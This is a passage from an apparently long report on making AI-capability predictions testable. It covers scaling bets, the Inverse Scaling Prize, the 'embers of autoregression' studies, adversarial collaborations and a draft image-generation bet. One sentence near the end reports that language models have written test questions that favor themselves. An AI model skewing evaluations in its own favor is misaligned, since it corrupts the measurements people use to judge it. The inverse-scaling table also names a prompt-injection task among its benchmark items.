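Later models have done much that GPT-3 couldn't, but Marcus can fairly answer that his 2022 claim concerned scaling alone. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (June 2022), he described his predictions as "tied not to time but to architecture". He said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if GPT-10 was "just like GPT-3, no extra bells and whistles, just bigger", and could follow whole novels and movies, answer subtle questions about the characters and tell us when to laugh.

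This is more than most critics offered at the time, but the condition conflicts with part of the test. GPT-3 takes only text, so a model that can watch a movie already has something extra. The novels would still have made a fair test. A model with GPT-3's design, trained only to predict text and without tools or added memory, would have refuted him if it answered open-ended questions about unpublished novels as well as careful readers do. A chatbot that passes after training on human feedback, images and reasoning problems doesn't refute him on those terms.

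It doesn't confirm his claim either. Developers may have added these things because scaling alone wasn't enough, or because they were a cheaper way to get the same improvement. We can't tell which without the larger plain model, which nobody had a commercial reason to finish.

Alexander's answer to Marcus included two forecasts that depend on the same distinction. He gave a 66% chance that the first AGI will descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3 without a shift to the symbolic methods Marcus favors, in which programmers build in explicit facts and rules. He gave a 40% chance that it will need no further paradigm shift of any kind. Marcus gave a 90% chance that AI needs a paradigm shift and an 80% chance that it needs symbolic methods, and he accepted both as bets. The table applies their 2022 statements to changes that developers have since made or might make.

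| Change | Marcus: is this still "just bigger"? | Alexander: is this still "no paradigm shift"? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More parameters and data | Yes | Yes |
| Longer inputs | Presumably, since the model must read novels | Yes, he says so |
| Images and other sensors | Unclear, since his own test includes movies | Yes, he says so |
| Training on human feedback | Unclear | Unclear |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | Unclear | Unclear |
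| Running code or searching the web | Probably not | Unclear |
| A memory of explicit facts that the model reads and edits | No | Probably not |

The most important unclear entry is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. It produced the "reasoning models" that appeared from late 2024. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* describes these models as "still fundamentally based on LLMs" with a lot of extra reinforcement learning. That description is fair, but someone who attributed GPT-3's failures to training on text prediction could equally say that a different kind of training fixed them, as that theory implied.

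Alexander's 40% forecast has another loophole, because it allows the AGI to differ from the AI of 2022 about as much as the AI of 2022 differed from the AI of 2015. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind every GPT model, in 2017, so a change as large as the transformer would apparently not count as a paradigm shift.

Commitments would be better if they listed specific ingredients instead of using the word "scaling". For each ingredient, the parties should write down whether a model that uses it can still decide the bet. They can also switch off some ingredients. Most developers let testers disable tools, and the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses described earlier show how much memory settings alone can change a score. Nobody can switch off reinforcement learning once a model has been trained with it, so testing its effect requires the developer to release the model from before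 that training.

### LeCun's moving table

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a similar claim about training on text in a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. When you push a table, an object sitting on it moves too. LeCun believed that no text explains this, so a model trained only on text would never learn it, whatever its size.

Current chatbots answer that question easily, but that alone doesn't refute him. Many have also learned from images, and all have had training beyond text prediction. Several websites also now carry transcripts of the interview, so there is a text that explains the matter.

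A fair test would use a model trained only on text and ask new questions about the same physics, such as what happens to a cup on a tray when a waiter starts walking. It should include cases where the object stays roughly where it was, as when someone whips a tablecloth out from under a plate. Otherwise a model could pass by always predicting that the object moves. The weakest part of LeCun's argument is the step from "no text explains this" to "a model can't learn it from text". A model could infer the rule from thousands of stories about spilled drinks and rattling dishes, though none of them states it.

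### The Inverse Scaling Prize

In 2022 a group of researchers offered money for tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) explains the reasoning: larger models are better at predicting text, but predicting what people write can conflict with doing what a user asks. Larger models should therefore do worse on tasks where the two conflict.

Entrants submitted at least 300 test questions, an argument for why the task mattered, and results from GPT-3 models of several sizes. The organizers also ran each task on unreleased models from Anthropic and DeepMind, to stop entrants from picking questions that exploited a quirk of GPT-3. Because marking right answers as wrong can make larger models look worse, the organizers paid people to answer samples from the winning tasks. Their answers matched the answer keys at least 98% of the time.

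The contest drew 99 submissions over two rounds. The organizers had planned a grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes and up to ten third prizes of $5,000. They awarded only third prizes, eleven in all, because no task met the criteria for a grand or second prize.

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) at Google then tried the eleven winning tasks on four sizes of PaLM, using the original prompts and scoring. The largest PaLM had used about 4.5 times as much computing power in training as any model in the contest.

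| Task | What the model has to do | Performance as PaLM grows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without fixing its mistakes | Falls, then rises |
| Memo Trap | End a famous quotation in a new way, as instructed | Falls, then rises |
| Modus Tollens | Conclude that P is false from "if P then Q" and "not Q" | Falls, then rises |
| NeQA | Answer questions that contain an added "not" | Falls, then rises |
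| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | Falls, then rises |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not by how it turned out | Falls, then rises |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve a problem after examples that mostly share one answer | Rises |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a symbol, such as π = 462 | Falls |
| Prompt Injection | Obey an instruction to ignore later instructions | Falls |
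| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | Falls |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that would help to answer a question | Falls |

A prediction that the next increase in size would make models worse would have been wrong on seven of the eleven tasks. On the other four, the result depended on the prompt. When Wei and colleagues added a single worked example, performance on three of them fell and then rose as models grew, and performance on Redefine stayed flat.

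But a rising curve doesn't mean that the model can do the task. On Resisting Correction and Modus Tollens, the largest PaLM at best roughly matched the smallest, and on NeQA even the best score was close to guessing. The reversals were therefore not yet evidence that size had solved these problems. Worked examples that included the reasoning helped more, and brought every size of PaLM close to 100% on Modus Tollens. That improvement came from a change in prompting, so it doesn't support the claim that size solved the problem.

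Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier distractor task, such as completing the quotation in the usual way. Small models would be unable to do either task, so they would guess. Medium models would do the distractor and get the wrong answer, while large models would ignore it and do the real task. This would explain the curves, but the researchers call it speculative and didn't test it. They could have measured how well each model did the distractor alone, then used the explanation to predict the model size at which performance on each of the four remaining tasks would start to improve. They warn that the measurement would be imperfect, because skill at the distractor may also help with the real task.

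### Registered predictions for future models

A prediction can specify more than the direction of a change. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) predicted scores on difficult tasks from scores on ordinary benchmarks. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources its developer used. Researchers normally fit a scaling law to three to five models from a single family, too few to show the shape of a sudden improvement. Ruan and colleagues combined 77 models from 21 families.

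They first looked for patterns in the models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Three measures, each combining the test scores, accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first, roughly a weighted average of all the scores, accounted for nearly 80%. Within a model family, these measures rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Families differed in how much ability they gained from the same computing power.

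The score on a harder task then follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here *x* is a weighted sum of the three measures plus a constant. As *x* goes from −4 to 4 in steps of 2, the score goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. A steady improvement in general ability can therefore produce little change in the score, then a sharp rise, then little change again. Someone with results from only three models could easily mistake this for an ability that appears suddenly. Some researchers had called such abilities "emergent" and argued that nobody can predict them from smaller models.

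Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to weaker models and checked them on stronger ones. In May 2024 they published their formulas and promised to report four months later how well these worked on new models. By September 1 they had results for 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was far more capable than the models used for fitting. They report that the registered formulas remained accurate on four supposedly emergent tasks: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. In the original tests, formulas that used only computing power did much worse.

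These predictions are conditional on the new model's benchmark scores and don't require a forecast of its size or release date. That makes them a good baseline for a skeptic. She can give the containment test to a few dozen existing models, fit the curve, and register a prediction that future models will fall well below it. Suppose the curve gives 85% for a model with certain benchmark scores, and she predicts less than 65%. If the model scores 83%, containment has improved along with other abilities, and she has no evidence of a special deficit. Her bet is likely to be hard to win, since the first measure alone covers nearly 80% of the variation and most abilities evidently improve together. She should also register how far below the curve a score must fall to count, because some models will fall below it by chance.

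### Deriving a failure from next-word prediction

The best example of a failure prediction tied to training is in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). Autoregression means predicting the next word from the words before it. The researchers asked what habits this training would leave in a model used for other tasks, much as people get back pain from walking upright on spines that evolved for walking on four legs.

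Their derivation starts by treating the model as looking for the most probable output given an input. By Bayes' rule,

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate fits the input. The second measures how probable that text is in general. Some tasks have only one right answer, such as decoding rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. A perfect decoder would give every wrong candidate a fit of zero, so the second factor, P(output), wouldn't matter. But a neural network's estimates are never perfect, so wrong candidates get a small nonzero fit, and a common sentence can score higher than the right answer.

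In one of the researchers' examples, the coded message said that some names were "chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 decoded it as "changed for security reasons". The invented numbers below illustrate how this can happen.

| Candidate | Estimated fit with the code | Relative probability of the sentence | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "chanted" (right) | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |
| "changed" (wrong) | 0.01 | 200 | 2.00 |

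The wrong sentence has the higher product, so the model chooses it. If a better model cut the 0.01 to 0.001, the wrong product would fall to 0.20 and the model would answer correctly. Under the theory, better models may therefore make fewer of these errors, but the remaining errors should still be in the same direction.

From this, McCoy and colleagues derived three predictions:

- *Output probability.* Models will do better when the right answer is probable text.
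- *Task frequency.* Models will do better on common versions of a task than on rare ones that are no more complex, because they have seen fewer examples of the rare ones.
- *Input probability.* Models will sometimes do better on probable inputs, but this effect will be weaker, because networks often cope well with new inputs.

To test the first prediction, they took ordinary sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones, and shuffled the result. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Decoding rot-13 takes the same steps for both, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the probable original sentences and 13% of the improbable altered ones.

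To test the effect of task frequency, they tried every shift from 1 to 25. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on each of the three shifts most common online (1, 3 and 13) and below 3% on all the others. It also did better at forming acronyms from the first letters of words than from the second letters, and at converting Celsius to Fahrenheit than at applying a similar formula with no everyday use. Input probability mattered little on most tasks. The exception was recalling public figures' birthdays, and that result also fitted the theory because a model can't work out a birthday and must have seen it.

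The researchers tested five models on eleven tasks. The effect of output probability was statistically significant in all but two of the cases they tested, and in one of those two the model scored zero throughout. GPT-4 did much better than the smaller GPT-3.5 but showed the same pattern.

The study has two gaps. The predictions and results appeared together, so the derivation is the only evidence readers have that the predictions came first. McCoy and colleagues also suspect that people are less sensitive to probability, but they didn't test any, and people might well find shuffled sentences harder to decode too. Without human scores, the result is evidence that training affects a model's performance, but not that the model fails to understand ciphers.

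### The retest on a model trained to reason

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model released in September 2024, let the researchers test their predictions on a system that hadn't existed when they first made them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) expected o1's reinforcement learning to help with orderly tasks such as ciphers. But they also assumed that o1 had first learned to predict text, so they expected some of the old pattern to remain.

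| Decoding rot-13 | Improbable sentences | Probable sentences | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 13% | 51% | 38 points |
| o1-preview | 47% | 92% | 45 points |

Both expectations came true. The new model was much better overall, but the gap was, if anything, larger. The model also used more tokens to work out improbable answers on all four tasks where the researchers checked this.

The prediction about task frequency did less well. On the original questions, o1 scored about the same on common and rare versions of a task. For example, it scored 100% on first-letter acronyms and 99.9% on second-letter ones. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the questions were too easy to reveal a difference, so they made harder ones. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. It was also better at rot-13 than at rot-12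 on less probable sentences. It got nearly all the acronyms right but used far more tokens on the rare kind.

This revision followed a disappointing result, but Lakatos would have accepted it because the harder questions could have shown no difference. The revision would have been stronger if the researchers had said beforehand what they would do when scores approached 100%. The token counts are also mixed, since three of the five pairs of tasks showed almost no difference. The retest covers only one model, so making the same claim about a current model would require running the questions again.

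The form of the prediction is the most useful part of this work for someone designing a commitment. McCoy and colleagues claimed that a model with this training history finds uncommon sentences harder to decode than common ones, not that language models can't decode ciphers. A higher overall score doesn't make that claim false, and neither does a better prompt if it is used for both kinds of sentence. When the researchers had GPT-4 reason step by step, its scores rose, but it still did better on common sentences. They also said that a model should do well if it can run a program to decode the message, because the program works equally well on common and uncommon sentences.

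One weakness of this form is that two scores near 0% or near 100% can't differ much. The researchers had to set aside two smaller models that scored zero on most tasks. A registration should therefore specify that the comparison counts only if the score on the easier questions is between, say, 20% and 95%, and it should include a harder set of questions in reserve.

A skeptic could apply this approach to questions about whether one object fits inside another. She would write 400 questions about familiar pairs, such as a book and a bag, and 400 about odd ones, such as a giant's teaspoon and a doll's bathtub, and state the sizes in both. If the model works from the sizes, the two sets should be equally hard. If it relies on what usually fits into what, it should do worse on the odd pairs. She could register a prediction that the gap will be at least ten points for any model first trained on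 next-word prediction, including those later trained in reasoning, and less than five for people. With scores around 80%, chance would seldom produce a gap of more than six points. A proponent who thinks reasoning training removes the reliance on familiar pairings would predict a gap of less than five points for the model as well.

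## Adversarial collaborations between skeptics and proponents

Even if a skeptic and a proponent both register predictions about a test, the loser can say afterward that he never accepted the test. In an adversarial collaboration, the two sides design the test together, so each has to raise its objections before there is a result.

### The procedure

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote a protocol for such studies. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, tried it out on a dispute of their own and published a revised version. They believed the method was new, but their *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had already done something similar. The main steps are these:

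1. *Agree on the question.* A researcher who wants to publish a critique proposes a joint study instead.
2. *Appoint an arbiter.* Both sides choose a colleague they trust, who settles disagreements and controls the data. If one side refuses to cooperate, the arbiter may publish with the other.
3. *State rival predictions.* Each side names results that would change its mind at least somewhat. It also says how it would interpret results it doesn't expect, and the arbiter writes all this down.
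4. *Design the test together.* If the sides disagree about someone's unpublished data, they include a replication.
5. *Allow a reply.* Everyone accepts in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose one more experiment.
6. *Fix how to report disagreement.* Everyone signs one article. The arbiter can write up the results and the agreed conclusions, and each side adds its own discussion, with a length limit set beforehand.

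The dispute was about Linda, a fictional woman who had cared about social justice as a student. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that most people think Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Separate groups made the same error when Kahneman and Tversky asked how many women like Linda were "bank tellers and active feminists". Ralph Hertwig suspected that the word "and" caused this error. Some people might have counted the bank tellers plus the feminists, just as "friends and colleagues" can mean both groups together. He proposed the wording "bank tellers and are feminists" and predicted that the error would disappear, while Kahneman predicted that it would remain.

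Barbara Mellers served as arbiter and collected the data. Each student estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fit one description, sometimes alongside unrelated filler descriptions. The error is present if the average estimate is clearly higher for Hertwig's wording than for bank tellers.

| Experiment | Fillers | Bank tellers | Hertwig's wording | Who was right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
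| 1, planned jointly | One | 24.6 | 40.2 | Kahneman |
| 2, proposed by Hertwig | None | 21.4 | 21.8 | Hertwig |
| 3, proposed by Kahneman | Five, with a ranking task | 14.3 | 22.8 | Kahneman |

Nobody had expected the fillers to matter so much. Both men had also predicted that a third wording, "bank tellers who are feminists", would produce no error, but it did in the first experiment. The results of that experiment were less clear than the table suggests, because a parallel story about a man named James produced no error with any wording. In the end Hertwig conceded that ambiguity was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman conceded that some conditions prevent it, but they still disagreed about why. Kahneman admitted that his new explanation was post hoc and listed experiments that could refute it.

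If the collaborators had stopped after the first experiment, Kahneman could have claimed a victory that the second experiment undercut. Limiting each side to one further experiment was also useful, and such a limit would be even more useful with language models because they are easy to retest.

### Analogies in altered alphabets

Researchers who disagreed about analogies in LLMs had made no such agreement. Many of their puzzles used strings of letters. For example, if *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* change to? The usual answer is *i j k m*.

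Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3 several kinds of analogy problem, including number puzzles modeled on a well-known intelligence test. GPT-3 matched or beat people in most settings. The researchers concluded that it could solve a broad range of analogy problems without any training on them.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 had seen similar puzzles in its training data. They rewrote the letter puzzles using a rearranged alphabet, and in some puzzles they moved letters by two places instead of one. They reasoned that if GPT-3 could solve unfamiliar analogies, it should do about as well in any alphabet, but it did worse on the rewritten puzzles. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell got a similar result in early 2024.

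Hodel and West relied on the linking assumption that a system with this ability will do equally well whatever the alphabet. The skeptics had supplied this assumption for the proponents, who rejected it. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a rearranged alphabet also tests counting, because the solver has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list. Language models were known to count badly. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code did about as well as people, but it did significantly worse without code. The model chose when to use code, and used it only to look up the letters' positions.

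By Lakatos's standard this was a reasonable revision, but the test changed more than one thing. The researchers told the plain GPT-4 to give only its answer, while the version with code usually reasoned at length first, so some or all of the improvement may have come from the reasoning. "About as well as people" is also a rough statement, because the researchers marked only 120 answers from the version with code, compared with 600 from the plain model, and its score could easily be off by eight or nine points.

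Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, later tested whether models could name the letter before or after a given one in each altered alphabet. The models mostly could. This is evidence against the counting explanation, though finding one letter's neighbor is easier than tracking several letters in a puzzle.

The two sides could have avoided a round of replies by agreeing in 2023 on how to separate counting from analogy. The testers could have printed each letter's position beside it, which would have removed the need to count. GPT-3's score should then have recovered if counting was the obstacle, and stayed low if the model couldn't apply a familiar rule to unfamiliar material. Under Kahneman's protocol, the arbiter would have asked Webb and colleagues beforehand how they would interpret a low score in the new alphabet.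 They might well have mentioned counting then, and Hodel and West would have tested it as another condition in their experiment rather than leaving it to the 2024 reply.

The two groups would also have had to decide whether a model may use code, the same question that divided people over Apple's puzzles. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that people don't need code to count letters, but they regard counting and analogy as separate abilities. A skeptic can answer that an ability is not very general if it depends on code. The two groups also used human scores differently. Webb and colleagues compared GPT-3 with people to judge how well it reasoned, whereas Hodel and West tested people only to confirm that their puzzles were fair.

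### COGITATE

The fullest example of an adversarial collaboration is COGITATE, which tested two theories of consciousness against each other. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a major role. Integrated information theory (IIT) equates consciousness with a network's power to influence itself, and its supporters expect the right kind of network to be mainly toward the back of the brain.

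Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory worked with neutral researchers to find predictions on which the two theories differed. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* before the group announced any results. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the full results two years later in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The group had registered its criteria for passing and failing and how it would interpret each outcome.

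The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letterlike shapes for between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded brain activity with MRI scanners (120 people), magnetic sensors (102) and electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients (34). Only the neutral teams collected and analyzed the data. For the MRI and magnetic sensor groups, the teams developed their methods on a third of the data and ran the final analysis on the rest.

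| Question | Workspace theory predicted | IIT predicted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where can researchers detect what someone is seeing? | At the front as well as the back | At the back, with nothing added by the front | The type of image at both; its orientation reliably only at the back |
| How long does the activity last? | A burst at the front when the image appears and another when it disappears | As long as the image is visible, at the back | No second burst at the front; some sustained activity at the back |
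| Which areas synchronize? | The front with areas that respond to that type of image, briefly | Areas at the back with one another, throughout | The registered measure supported neither |

The worst failure for workspace theory was the missing second burst of activity. None of the 655 electrodes at the front of the brain showed the predicted pattern, though the same analysis found it at ten electrodes elsewhere, so the method could detect it. For IIT, the worst failure was the lack of sustained synchronization. A second, exploratory measure did find brief connections of the kind workspace theory predicted, but the group hadn't registered that measure as the deciding test.

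Some of the agreed criteria were lenient. IIT passed the duration test because the criteria required sustained activity for only one feature of the image, such as its type. Information about a face's orientation faded after half a second, although people presumably still saw which way the face was turned. The parties had also agreed that the first prediction wasn't critical for IIT, so a failure there would have counted less against IIT than against workspace theory. The parties disclosed these choices, but a reader who only counts passes and failures will miss them.

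### How the defenders responded

Ferrante and colleagues reported disagreement much as Kahneman had suggested. The neutral team presented its conclusions, and then each side gave its own interpretation. IIT's defenders said the study supported their overall claim about the back of the brain. They thought the missing synchronization might be due to having only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas that mattered for their prediction, compared with 472 at the front. They also complained that the neutral team had relaxed a registered rule for selecting electrodes.

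The team had relaxed the rule because it had so few electrodes, but it reported similar results under the stricter one. It could have avoided much of this argument by registering a minimum number of electrodes, below which the test wouldn't count. Doctors place electrodes where patients need them, so the researchers knew beforehand that coverage might be poor. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* describes a follow-up in monkeys and mice that could test the excuse of poor coverage, because researchers can choose where to put the electrodes.

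A defense of the other theory, *GNW theoretical framework and the "Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories ..."*, argues that the results confirmed several key predictions, including the first burst. It adds that participants could see every image clearly, so the study couldn't test the theory's most central predictions, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. The study did leave out that comparison, but its design had been public since 2023, and Stanislas Dehaene, the theory's leading advocate, co-wrote the protocol. The objection also doesn't explain the missing second burst. Ferrante and colleagues had chosen clear images so that nobody could blame a failure on a weak signal.

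Both theories also have a mathematical or computational core that the study didn't test directly. The predictions concerned where and when brain activity occurs, so a defender can revise those details and keep the core, as the Duhem–Quine thesis implies. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* calls all three predictions "quite peripheral" because they depend on so many extra assumptions. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025) describes this as regrettable but necessary to make the theories comparable at all.

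A skeptic of AI understanding might think that understanding requires a causal model of the world, while a proponent might think it requires only reliable use of concepts. They can probably agree on a test only by leaving those definitions out. They should write down beforehand what the test omits, so that the losing side doesn't later present the omission as a discovery.

The neutral researchers gave no overall verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. A simpler bet did produce a winner. In 1998 the philosopher David Chalmers bet the neuroscientist Christof Koch that science would not locate the seat of consciousness in the brain within 25 years, and Koch conceded in 2023. Koch was also one of IIT's representatives in COGITATE, but he could concede the bet without giving up IIT because he only had to admit that the question was still open.

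### How much people change their minds

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports answers from 29 people who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations, including three who had served as arbiters. The researchers had contacted 87 people from 18 collaborations. Most respondents said the work was harder than an ordinary project, often because the two sides took so long to agree on definitions and methods. Some thought this saved time later, since they argued about the design before they had data instead of afterward. Most rated the result as better than their other research, and nobody rated it worse. Of the 29, 27 would do it again, nine of them only under particular circumstances.

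Participants reported surprisingly little conflict, most of it minor. But nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, and those people probably had the worst experiences. The findings also rely on participants' own accounts, because the researchers didn't measure anyone's beliefs before and after collaborating.

About 34% said that someone had changed their views, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Nobody said that the results favored the other side, and five people complained that their opponents hadn't moved far enough. Isch and colleagues don't know of any adversarial collaboration in which one side openly admitted a thorough defeat. One arbiter's explanation was that both sides usually turn out to have exaggerated. That fits the Linda experiments, but it can't easily explain why every participant who thought one side had won thought it was their own.

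Kahneman wasn't surprised by such stubbornness. His lecture *Adversarial Collaboration* has his remark "People don't change their minds" as its heading. According to Nautilus, he thought the method could be valuable anyway, because other people might change theirs. For a dispute about AI understanding, this suggests writing the agreed consequence mainly for onlookers. A skeptic may never admit she was wrong, but before the test she can sign a statement that a score above 75% should make a neutral reader doubt her view.

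### Worried and unworried forecasters

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran a collaboration among 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. It published its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, in 2024. The worried participants were all experts in relevant fields, while most of the unworried ones were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests.

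By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the unworried group's was 0.12%. Neither group had moved much toward the other. Both groups also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. The institute calculated that the answer to one of the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of roughly 20.

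If two groups assign the same probability to an event, learning whether it happens can't be expected to bring their estimates of a disputed claim closer together. Each group's updated estimate, averaged over the possible outcomes, must equal its current one, so the average difference between the groups stays the same. A question can be expected to narrow the gap only if the groups also disagree about its answer, in which case each expects the other to change its estimate more. Skeptics and proponents choosing a test of understanding should first check that their forecasts of the score differ.

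The groups' estimates were closer over a longer timescale. For a wider range of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, the median estimate was 40% in the worried group and 30% in the unworried one. The groups apparently disagreed a good deal about how soon such harms would happen, and questions that can be answered by 2030 can do little to settle what will happen by 2100, let alone later.

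### A joint study of language models

Neither of these collaborations tested whether an AI system understands anything. None of the 17 projects that Isch and colleagues list is about AI, although they did their main search in spring 2022, before ChatGPT came out. If skeptics and proponents have since designed a joint study of understanding in language models, it isn't well known. In the exchange over analogies, people on both sides ran careful experiments, but they published them as replies to one another.

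Speed is an obstacle. COGITATE took more than two years from published protocol to published paper, long enough for most language models to become obsolete. But most of the negotiation concerns the questions, the controls and the meaning of a score, none of which depends on a particular model. The parties can settle these first and choose the model last, using a rule like the one Thomas and colleagues used to select the next release. They can then run the test in a day and repeat it on later models.

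Finding willing opponents may be harder. Isch and colleagues suspect that people who doubt their own theory are especially reluctant to take part, and suggest recruiting a theory's less prominent supporters instead. For example, a former student of a prominent skeptic might represent the skeptic's view well and have less to lose by conceding a point.

Language models can also help set up adversarial collaborations. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used them in a dispute about how people estimate the share of minority faces in a display. Both camps had written about whether people overestimate more when those faces belong to a group that is also a minority in their own community. The models extracted the competing claims, identified the central disagreements and drafted possible experiments. The researchers refined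 the drafts into two preregistered experiments that varied the faces and the communities independently. People overestimated more when the minority in the display was also a minority in their community, and the camps' confidence in the key hypotheses converged.

Such convergence is encouraging given the record of earlier collaborations, but the models may not have caused it. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues didn't compare their project with one that had no AI assistance, and a clear result from a well-designed experiment might have had the same effect.

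They also suggest that an AI tool can act as an impartial observer and make the process seem fairer. That is plausible for a dispute about faces, but less so for one about language models themselves. A skeptic would have good reason to object if a model decided what counts as understanding, and LLMs have already written questions that favor themselves. The parties could still ask a model to list each side's claims and point out where the two sides use the same word differently, then correct the list themselves. They should keep the test questions out of that conversation.

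## A complete commitment worked through

Marcus replied to Alexander's victory post in July 2025. He wrote that in less than an hour he had found half a dozen pictures that GPT-4o composed wrongly, with errors "evident even to a teenager". He blamed limits built into LLMs, predicted that such counterexamples would be no harder to find in late 2027, and offered Alexander another bet. Alexander had closed his post by inviting bets from people who disagreed with him, but neither post contains terms for a new bet.

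The prediction has a date but leaves open which system to test, who will look for counterexamples and who will decide what counts as one. The commitment below, devised for this report as an illustration, fills those gaps. Neither Marcus nor Alexander has agreed to it. "The skeptic" and "the proponent" are placeholders for whoever is willing to sign.

### The draft

1. *Claim.* The skeptic says that at the end of 2027 ordinary people will still easily find short descriptions that a leading image system draws wrongly. The proponent says they won't.
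2. *Linking assumption.* Both sides accept that a system that reliably works out how the parts of a short description fit together would defeat most testers, and that a system that doesn't would not.
3. *System.* By November 15, 2027, the proponent names one publicly available system and a reserve, each by its dated version. The system may rewrite the prompt, reason, write code and check its own picture. It gets one prompt per picture, and nobody corrects it.
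4. *Test.* Between December 1 and 15, 2027, twenty testers have one hour each to try prompts on the system. Each submits up to six. The organizer then generates five new images from every submitted prompt.
5. *Failure.* An image is wrong if at least two of three blind raters say that something the prompt asks for is missing or incorrect. A prompt is a confirmed failure if at least three of its five images are wrong and at least two of three illustrators draw it correctly.
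6. *Threshold.* A tester succeeds by finding three confirmed failures of different kinds. The skeptic's prediction is true if 14 or more testers succeed and false if 11 or fewer do. Twelve or 13 is inconclusive.
7. *Judge.* A referee chosen by both sides rejects prompts that break the rules, without seeing any images, and settles everything else the text leaves open.
8. *Consequence.* Each side signs the statements given further on.

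The parties would lodge this with a registry, along with the details that a good registration template asks for.

### Which prompts and pictures count

Clause 6 refers to kinds of failure, which can be listed from the skeptics' examples. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (Davis, 2025), Ernest Davis gave GPT-4o 17 old prompts about unusual parts and wholes. He allowed up to three tries at each, explaining the mistake after each wrong picture. It had failed 11 of the 17 in November 2024, but in July 2025 it failed only four of those, plus one new prompt. In *Image generation*, Marcus tried Google's Imagen 4 in June 2025.

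| Kind | Example | Result in mid-2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong number of parts | A rabbit with four ears | GPT-4o: right first time |
| Missing part | A bicycle with no wheels | GPT-4o: failed |
| Swapped part | An airplane with eagle's wings | GPT-4o: failed |
| Part named by its use | A bicycle with the parts you push with your feet in orange | GPT-4o: failed, according to Davis |
| Reversed roles | A horse riding an astronaut | Imagen 4: failed four times out of four |
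| Several objects, each with its own color and shape | A red cone on a gray cube on a blue cylinder, with a green cube nearby | Imagen 4: failed |

Two of Davis's four failures show why the parties need a checklist taken from the prompt's wording. He asked for a coffee cup with many holes and rejected the result because the coffee would leak out. He rejected the first bicycle with orange pedals because only one pedal was visible and a handlebar pointed the wrong way. Both complaints are sensible, but the prompts hadn't mentioned leaks, handlebars or a view of both pedals. A tester who cares about such things can put them in the prompt.

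Unrequested extras shouldn't count either, unless they contradict the prompt. Willison (2026) shows a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican. The model also added a road sign nobody had asked for.

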